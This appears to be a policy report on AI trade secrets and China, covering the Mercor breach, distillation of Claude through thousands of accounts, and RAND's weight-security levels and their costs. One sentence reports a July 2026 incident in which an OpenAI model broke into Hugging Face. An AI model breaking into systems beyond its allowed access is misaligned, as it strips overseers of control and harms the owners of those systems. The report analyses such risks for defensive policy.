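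The 2026 breach of Mercor became known much faster. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a hacking group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their products to AI services. The code, which collected login details, was found and removed within hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

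Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed on 30 March to have Mercor's data. The four-terabyte figure that Toner repeated to the Senate comes from the gang, and Mercor confirmed the breach but not the amount. The gang published samples that appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the stolen data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, without exclusive rights, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million every day. The price matters to the contest with China because, if even a small part of the material was expert training data, a buyer could get it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. The buyer might also learn from the files which skills the laboratories were trying to teach their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and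 OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to try to get the data, but he has no evidence that any of them did. He also points out that China has its own companies that prepare specialist data. The breach shows that a laboratory can lose valuable material without anybody breaking into it, so rules that cover only the largest AI developers would leave a gap.

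### Weights

Toner told senators that thieves had already taken trade secrets from top firms. She gave examples for algorithmic secrets (OpenAI's messages), hardware (Ding's files), and training data (Mercor's data), but none for finished models.

The Gladstone report alleges security flaws at OpenAI and Chinese spying on every frontier laboratory. These claims come closest to describing a confirmed theft of model weights, but neither does.

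There are several possible explanations for the lack of known thefts of model weights. Several terabytes of weights are harder to move undetected than a few sentences, and Lohn suggested that until 2026 China may not have thought the weights were worth the effort of stealing. A competent intelligence service may also have taken weights without leaving a trace.

### Distillation

Of all the routes, the laboratories have published the largest numbers for distillation, which requires only customer accounts. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google made similar accusations around the same time.

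All these companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic decided for itself which exchanges counted as distillation. But three American companies examined the use of their own models and came to the same conclusion, so the accusations are hard to dismiss as one company's mistake.

Anthropic's figures are better evidence of the Chinese developers' effort than of how much they benefited. The figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the volume on a single account may not look suspicious. If the average answer was 1,000 words long, the answers would total 16 billion words, less than 1% of the trillions that a laboratory uses to train a leading model. But a good answer from Claude may be far more useful than a random web page, particularly in post-training. Only the developers know which answers they used and how much their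 models improved as a result.

Moonshot has also faced accusations over Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Anthropic had published its figures by April, so Moonshot could have used the exchanges they cover to help train Kimi K3. Even if it did, the figures wouldn't show how much of the model's ability came from Claude and how much from Moonshot's own work.

The US government has gradually adopted the companies' accusation. The White House issued a memo on the subject in April. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which helps to defend civilian networks, said in a joint advisory that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models. The agencies' statement is more credible than a competitor's complaint, though they may have relied partly on the laboratories' own data.

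In the House report of November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China made the boldest claim, that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence to close the gap". They also wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a user is. The claim about the gap goes well beyond this finding, which does not show how much the gap shrank as a result.

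The committees' inquiry was poorly suited to measuring that. They asked for documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, to learn why American companies use Chinese models. Those companies could explain why a cheap model appealed to them, but they couldn't know how its developer had trained it. The committees also spoke to AI developers and received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex, so they may have better evidence that isn't public.

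The same finding about distillation includes the charge that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. If this is true, China gets some of its help from American suppliers without needing false accounts, and laboratory security wouldn't stop that.

Toner thinks distillation is probably not the main reason China keeps up, which is compatible with the Institute for Progress's estimate that it halves the American lead. Distillation could move China forward by several months while its engineers, chips and reading of published research contribute more. The committees' claim that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on American models might be compatible too, because "much" is vague. The dispute is over how far behind China would be without distillation, and nobody has tested that on a leading Chinese model.

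A House bill could lead to sanctions on the companies responsible. The November report recommends sharing information about threats and penalizing what it calls illicit extraction. Sharing information seems the safer course. Chinese companies can spread their accounts across several American laboratories, and each laboratory sees only its own part. Toner supports information sharing but warns that strict detection would also block legitimate customers, and that a narrow campaign against distillation could draw attention away from spies and hackers.

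The sanctions law used against Zhisuan concerns stolen trade secrets, so it is unclear whether it could also be used against a company that distills a competitor's model. Toner thinks distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it let the company recreate the competitor's training data. A new law on distillation would make it unnecessary to show this.

| Target | What the taker got | Who took it | Who says so | When the public learned |
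|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Chip and data-centre designs | Linwei Ding, an employee | A jury | March 2024 |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | A private individual | OpenAI | July 2024 |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Unconfirmed, up to four terabytes | Lapsus$ | Lapsus$ | Within days |
| Anthropic, by early 2026 | More than 16 million exchanges with Claude | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Anthropic | Early 2026 |

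### Did the secrets leak, as Aschenbrenner predicted?

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought the laboratories would pull years ahead of China without these leaks. The 24 months ended in June 2026, and the American lead is still only about half a year.

Leaked secrets would explain the small gap, so he may have been right. But the gap could also have arisen because Chinese companies distilled American models, read American papers, or made the same discoveries themselves, and they have certainly done some of each.

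None of the known thefts fits the forecast well. Ding did most of his copying, and the hacker got into OpenAI, more than a year before Aschenbrenner published. The Mercor breach happened when he predicted, but the thieves were criminals and it is unclear what they got. Distillation also happened when he predicted, and it involved China. His supporters could fairly say that he was right about Chinese companies taking American abilities on a large scale and wrong only about how. But a company that distils a model gets the model's answers and has to work out the method itself, and locking down the laboratories would not have kept out paying customers.

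The small gap is strong evidence of leaks only for someone who already accepts the second half of Aschenbrenner's forecast, that American laboratories would otherwise have pulled years ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that key secrets leaked, and that a small gap was 90% likely if they did. If Aschenbrenner was right, a small gap without leaks might have been only 10% likely, and seeing one should raise the person's confidence in a leak to 90%. But if distillation, published work and Chinese research made a small gap 70% likely even without leaks, confidence should rise only to 56%.

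Reasoning models are the best test of that belief. DeepSeek released R1 seven months after the forecast, before the predicted period of leaks had begun. OpenAI's secret method may have leaked sooner than Aschenbrenner expected, but it seems more likely that DeepSeek didn't need it, because DeepSeek published an account of its own method and no evidence of a theft has emerged. DeepSeek might also have learned something from the answers of OpenAI's models.

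### What could tell the explanations apart

Timing can rule out some explanations for how a Chinese company gained an ability, because the company can't distil a model it has no way to query or learn from a paper nobody has published. If a Chinese model gained an unusual ability while the only American model with that ability was still unreleased and its methods unpublished, the remaining explanations would be theft, a private leak or independent discovery.

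Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, may have taken some of its newest model's hacking skill from American laboratories. The House committees' chairmen wrote that in September 2026 an American developer found the model about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks on software. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier and had withheld it from general release, so Zhipu could not have distilled it through ordinary accounts. But Zhipu could have learned from other American models with strong hacking skills that were on sale by then. It could also have trained the skill itself, since a computer can check automatically whether an attack works.

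Small details would be better evidence of copying than overall ability. Two teams working on the same problem may well find the same general idea, but they are unlikely to choose the same arbitrary settings, make the same mistakes or use the same private names. American laboratories could look for such coincidences in the detailed papers that Chinese companies publish. They could also plant false details in internal documents and watch for them to turn up elsewhere, as mapmakers used to invent streets to catch copiers.

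American laboratories can check for stolen weights even more directly, by comparing their own weights with those that Chinese companies publish for many of their best models. A lightly retrained copy would probably still closely resemble the original. No laboratory has announced a match, which makes it less likely that a Chinese company has stolen a model and published a modified copy. This comparison would not reveal a stolen model that an intelligence agency used privately, or that a company used only to generate training data for a different model.

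Washington could learn whether distillation or leaks help China more by closing one route at a time. If the laboratories blocked most distillation and China fell to about 13 months behind, as the Institute for Progress's estimate implies it would, distillation would look important. If the gap grew after the laboratories tightened internal security but before they did much about distillation, leaks would better explain how China had kept up. But the laboratories and the government are trying to close both routes at once while also changing the rules on chips, so it will be hard to say which measure worked.

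### The thefts that nobody noticed

Any conclusion from the public record depends on how likely thefts are to become public. If each theft by a state had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that the public had heard of none after five thefts. If each had a 50% chance, the probability that the public had heard of none would be 3%. So the lack of a known case is reassuring only if laboratories are good at catching spies and either they or the government disclose the thefts afterwards.

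Ding's case suggests that AI companies are not very good at detecting theft. He was an amateur, and Google had a large security operation and logs of what he did, yet for 19 months it missed the first 1,000 files he copied. It might have missed them for longer if he had not uploaded more from China and then presented his start-up at an investor conference. A professional spy would avoid such mistakes, so the public record probably overrepresents careless employees and boastful criminals relative to intelligence officers.

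Companies and governments also keep some of what they know secret. OpenAI kept quiet about a breach it had detected, and intelligence agencies rarely reveal what they know about a foreign intelligence service. Classified files may already record some of what has been taken.

None of this is evidence that China has stolen the key secrets. Treating the absence of known thefts as a sign of the thieves' skill makes the claim that they stole them impossible to disprove.

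Better reporting would help more than further argument about the size of the gap. Khanna's letter asked five companies for every known attempt to steal their weights, including those that failed. A list of failed attempts would show how often people try, what they target and how far they get before anyone notices, though it would omit attempts that nobody detected.

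## Whether security against China is feasible, and what it costs

Google took 19 months to notice that an employee was copying its files for his own start-up. A Chinese intelligence service would be much harder to catch. Specialists disagree about whether any laboratory could keep one out, and nobody has measured how much the attempt would slow research.

### How RAND worked out its levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that introduced SL1 to SL5, begins by listing 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used in real attacks. They include guessing passwords, bribing staff, reading the electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment, and breaking in with guns.

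RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier laboratories and six government specialists in information security. It asked them how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. It then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it is meant to stop.

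The scores are rough averages of opinion, and they are least reliable for China. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, break-ins, tampering by suppliers and what leading states can do. RAND suspected it had underestimated states, because most of their operations never become public.

The study's main practical finding is that good security in one area doesn't make up for gaps in another. A laboratory with excellent software can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup copy. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or other non-state groups, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

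### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each level includes everything required by the levels below it. The table gives some of what RAND adds at each one.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Dedicated devices under central control | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use |
| How staff reach them | Through software that makes copying difficult | Through specialised hardware | Only under supervision |
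| People | A programme to detect insider threats | Integrity tests for employees, vetting of investors | Bodyguards or similar protection for key staff |
| Suppliers | As secure as the laboratory | Audited hardware, approved software only | In-house or extremely reliable sources only |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL3 would be demanding for a company but would still look like corporate security. At SL4, the laboratory stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It also uses confidential computing, in which a chip protects the weights even while running the model, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. SL5 requires security equivalent to that for top-secret government information.

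Nevo and colleagues thought laboratories could take most of the urgent steps within about a year if they prioritized them. These include moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outsiders to attack the company as a real thief would. The measures needed against the most capable states might take five years. Engineers would have to develop hardware that holds the weights and lets out only the model's answers, and build isolated networks for training and research.

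In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being. Its experts also disagreed about the security measures that would most disrupt daily work. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a laboratory cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

### Progress towards SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes laboratory staff, chip suppliers and national security officials, is trying to turn RAND's top security level (SL5) into something engineers can build. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It deals first with buildings, hardware and staff, which take the longest to prepare. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to work at that level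 all the time.

Some of the necessary technology is still missing. According to the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chipmakers do not design their protections to withstand physical attack. The draft would also have staff move large amounts of data on physical media, such as disks, instead of over a network. The task force's *Open Questions* says this could severely limit or rule out training a model at several sites at once unless someone finds a way to secure the connections between them.

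Running a finished model is easier to secure than training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run trained models, using devices that let data flow in only one direction. It concludes that engineers could build these sites now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. This is a big change from RAND's verdict two years earlier, but it applies only to running models, and a spy could still steal a model from the site where it was trained.

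The cost is also uncertain. *After Mythos*, published by the think tank IAPS in May 2026, recommends a small pilot project to find out whether advanced security is feasible for running models and how much it would cost. A proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), written by researchers behind the original RAND study, puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars.

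### How secure the laboratories are now

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade and used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed in early 2024 that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 (Ladish (2024), *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). Thiergart gave a similar estimate in May 2025, but thought the most advanced laboratories might be starting on parts of SL4.

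Since then, the companies have described individual measures more often than overall security levels. OpenAI, for example, has described better encryption of its model weights. None of the companies commits to SL5 in its safety policies.

The July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face is also discouraging. It shows that at least some research systems were far from isolated, though not that the model's weights could have left the same way. A reasonable guess is that the best laboratories are now around SL3, with some SL4 measures in place. That might stop another insider like Linwei Ding, but probably not a professional spy backed by the Chinese state.

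### Could anyone keep China out?

Aschenbrenner thought only a government effort could secure AI laboratories against China. Situational Awareness cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China would probably still get the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if stealing them was its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. The government can investigate employees more thoroughly than a private company can, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres with soldiers. It also knows how state hackers work.

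The estimate comes from one anonymous person, but the reasons behind it are good. Ladish adds that a company can't properly test its defences against a state. The outsiders it hires to simulate attacks can't legally plant spies or threaten people's families, and they know far less about such methods than intelligence agencies do. RAND also expected that SL5 would need help from the national security agencies.

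Government involvement does not guarantee security, though. Ladish points out that China stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors, even though the US government had strong reasons to protect the designs. He favours a partnership between government and industry, because the best defensive engineers mostly work for technology companies and the government would struggle to pay them enough.

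More pessimistic specialists think even SL5 would fail against an attack that a state made a top national priority. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said that no system could significantly hinder the most capable states, while others thought SL3 would keep out everyone. RAND's SL5 is designed to withstand an attacker with roughly the capacity of 1,000 leading experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Aschenbrenner expects China to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people. If he is right, the attack would be larger than SL5 is designed to withstand.

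The pessimists also doubt that companies would accept the isolation and supplier restrictions that SL5 requires. They expect laboratories to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. That seems likely if companies are left to themselves. The claim that SL5 would fail is harder to judge, because nobody has attacked such a system and a successful thief would keep the theft secret.

Others would settle for making theft slower and more expensive. Thiergart is confident that laboratories can at least greatly increase an attacker's costs. Ladish thinks a leading state can break into almost any target but has to choose its targets carefully, because each use of an unknown software flaw risks revealing it. RAND cautions that states reuse their tools and networks of agents, so one more attack costs them much less than it would cost a private hacker starting from nothing.

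Delaying a theft helps even if China eventually succeeds. If the US leads by six months, making a thief wait two months prevents more than half the damage. A lab can impose a delay by limiting how fast data can leave the building. If the weights fill three terabytes, copying them out at a limit of about 190 kilobytes a second would take six months. At six bytes a word, that limit would still let out nearly 3 billion words a day, more than any research team could read.

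A public service has to send out much more data. If 100 million customers each received 1,000 words a day, the answers would come to about 600 gigabytes daily. A thief who could use all of a limit that loose could take the weights in five days. Such limits therefore suit an unreleased model much better than a popular one. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so fiercely about them, with some considering them extremely useful and others considering them ineffective and harmful to normal use.

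Except when the model is an automated AI researcher, delaying its theft is a better strategy for protecting the US lead than for preventing a catastrophe, because a dangerous model may need guarding long after China has one as good.

### Ideas in researchers' heads

Limiting the rate of outbound data does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. At 190 kilobytes a second, a 300-word description of a new training method would take about a hundredth of a second to send. Many researchers could also memorise a training method and repeat it to someone else, whereas IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can do this with terabytes of weights.

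Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for secrets to leak. The experts they consulted considered human methods highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. An amateur who could never get into a data centre might learn something useful from a researcher's conference talk, and the researcher might not realise that anything had leaked.

The main defence is to give each person only some of the information. This security measure slows research the most, because researchers often make progress by noticing that someone else's result solves their own problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for secrets. At the top two, researchers would work in shielded rooms and accept limits on travel and communication. They think protecting secrets this way would hurt productivity more than protecting weights to the same standard. Thiergart, who wants laboratories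 to be able to reach SL5, thought the strict separation used in secret government programmes would be too costly for AI companies.

However, many of the basic measures cause little disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think SL1 and SL2 add little to daily work, and that companies could reach SL3 and still look like companies. SL3 measures include classifying information, separating networks and watching for insider threats. They also note that a laboratory might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its ideas. Aschenbrenner wanted the ideas protected first. He may be right about their value, but strongly protecting them also does the most harm to research.

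### Is 90% speed better than losing everything?

The earlier measure of lead lost (months of lead multiplied by months of time) gives a rough test of Aschenbrenner's claim that research at 90% speed is better than having everything stolen.

If security slows American research by 10% and China continues at its usual pace, after t months America is 0.1t months behind where it would have been. Over 24 months the loss adds up to 0.1 × 24²/2, or 28.8. This is how it compares with theft from a six-month lead:

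| What happens over 24 months | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| One theft | 18 |
| A 10% slowdown and no theft | 28.8 |
| Four thefts, six months apart | 72 |
| A theft every three months | 108 |
| China draws level at the start and stays level | 144 |

Aschenbrenner is clearly right on the comparison he chose, because losing everything for two years would do five times as much damage as a 10% slowdown. But the slowdown does more damage than a single theft, so security that causes it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 1.6 thefts in two years or reduces the chance of a permanent loss by at least 20 percentage points. If the security stopped only half of all attempts, it would be worthwhile only if more than three attempts would otherwise have succeeded in that time.

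He offered 10% as an example, not a measurement, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Slowdown | Lead lost over 24 months | Thefts it must prevent | Or cut in the chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8 | 0.3 | 4 points |
| 5% | 14.4 | 0.8 | 10 points |
| 10% | 28.8 | 1.6 | 20 points |
| 25% | 72 | 4 | 50 points |
| 50% | 144 | More than 4 | 100 points |

Measures that slow research only slightly are therefore easy to justify. A 2% slowdown would be worthwhile if it prevented one theft every six years. At the other extreme, Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of a company's budget. If that made research a third slower, the loss would be 96, which is more than the loss from four thefts. But spending a third of the budget on security might slow research by much less than a third.

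A longer lead greatly strengthens the case for security. With a 24-month lead, closer to what Aschenbrenner expected, the US loses 288 to one theft, ten times the 28.8 it loses to the 10% slowdown. It may lose less than 28.8 to the slowdown, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models, and slower American progress would give them less to learn from.

Aschenbrenner cares most about the lead at the moment somebody builds an automated AI researcher, which a total over two years can hide. After 24 months at 90% speed, a six-month lead shrinks to 3.6 months. Without the slowdown, America would keep all six months, or none if China stole the model at the last minute. If only the lead when the automated researcher arrives counts, the slowdown is worth accepting when it eliminates a chance of theft greater than 40%.

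The laboratory could do better by delaying the slowdown. If it works normally for 18 months and then accepts a 25% slowdown for the last six, it ends with a lead of 4.5 months. Its total loss is 4.5, compared with 72 if it had worked at the slower speed throughout. This is a strong argument for the SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare the buildings and hardware early but delay the most disruptive rules. IFP also wants the country to have the option of SL5 before deciding whether to use it.

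The plan has two weaknesses. It depends on somebody recognising the critical moment at least six months ahead. Training methods may also leak while the laboratory is still working normally, so the plan is better suited to protecting model weights than training methods.

### Why a company spends too little

Companies have good reasons to protect their models, which are expensive and sell well. Ladish thinks those reasons could get them to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. IFP says this is because a company suffers only part of the damage when someone steals or tampers with its model. For example, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company would lose no peacetime profits.

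Suppose better security costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the security saves the company $400 million on average, which is less than its price, so the company won't buy it. If the same theft would cost the country $20 billion, the country gains $4 billion on average and should want the company to go ahead. These figures are invented, but the company gains less from security than the country does whenever much of the loss falls on other people.

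Competition between laboratories makes security harder to achieve. Suppose five laboratories have equally good models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its model to China. The chance that China gets at least one is 67%. If one laboratory made itself perfectly secure, that chance would fall only to 59%, and the laboratory would have paid for security its rivals didn't buy. If all five halved their risk, the chance would fall to 41%.

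### What the government could do about it

Shared standards would keep a laboratory from being put at a disadvantage for doing more on security than its competitors, but only if every laboratory had to follow them. Such standards are at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), by NIST, the US government's standards agency, is a first draft that compares threats with existing defences and makes basic recommendations. A workshop agenda that NIST (2026) published in July also lists a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework from CAISI.

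AI needs its own security standard because ordinary security measures don't always suit it. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools made for offices may not handle the amount of data moving through an AI cluster, and that shutting a cluster down to investigate wastes expensive computing time. But a standard can encourage companies to just meet its listed requirements instead of looking for their own weak points. RAND acknowledged this risk when it designed its security levels.

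Lohn wants federal rules that are more detailed than the state laws. He would limit them to companies that can afford to comply, and cites California's $500 million revenue threshold as one way to identify those companies. If Congress won't act, he suggests that CISA might be able to issue binding orders to AI companies, as another agency has done for pipelines and railways. He also describes CISA as understaffed, so it might have trouble checking that companies obeyed.

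Congress has told the Pentagon to put security conditions in its contracts. These conditions give companies a clear reason to comply, but may not cover the unreleased models that China most wants.

Much of the benefit of securing laboratories goes to the country, and public funding addresses this most directly. IFP would have the government pay for research into secure hardware, then for small test facilities, and finally for full-scale SL5 data centres, which the government would own. This makes sense for technology that no single company has enough reason to develop. Paying rich companies for basic measures they can already afford would be a poor use of public money, and a secure data centre won't protect laboratories' best models if they are kept elsewhere.

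Lohn's broadest proposal is to make public support depend on security, so that taxpayers don't end up helping China. That support includes electricity, water, financial guarantees and exemptions from various rules. Thiergart has similarly suggested cheaper power or looser building rules for companies that reach a certain level of security.

This could work better than contract conditions, because a laboratory needs power for its secret models as well as the ones it sells. It would also reward a company for security that mostly benefits the country. But somebody would have to inspect the company's defences against an agreed standard instead of relying on its promise, and officials would have to be willing to delay a data centre that failed, even while telling voters that America must build faster than China.

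Attaching conditions to public support, and enforcing them with inspections, seems the best way to get all the leading laboratories to SL3 and towards SL4. SL5 would still need public money, because it requires chips and secure training networks that don't yet exist, and conditions alone can't produce them. The government could start paying to develop them now without yet making any laboratory slow down.
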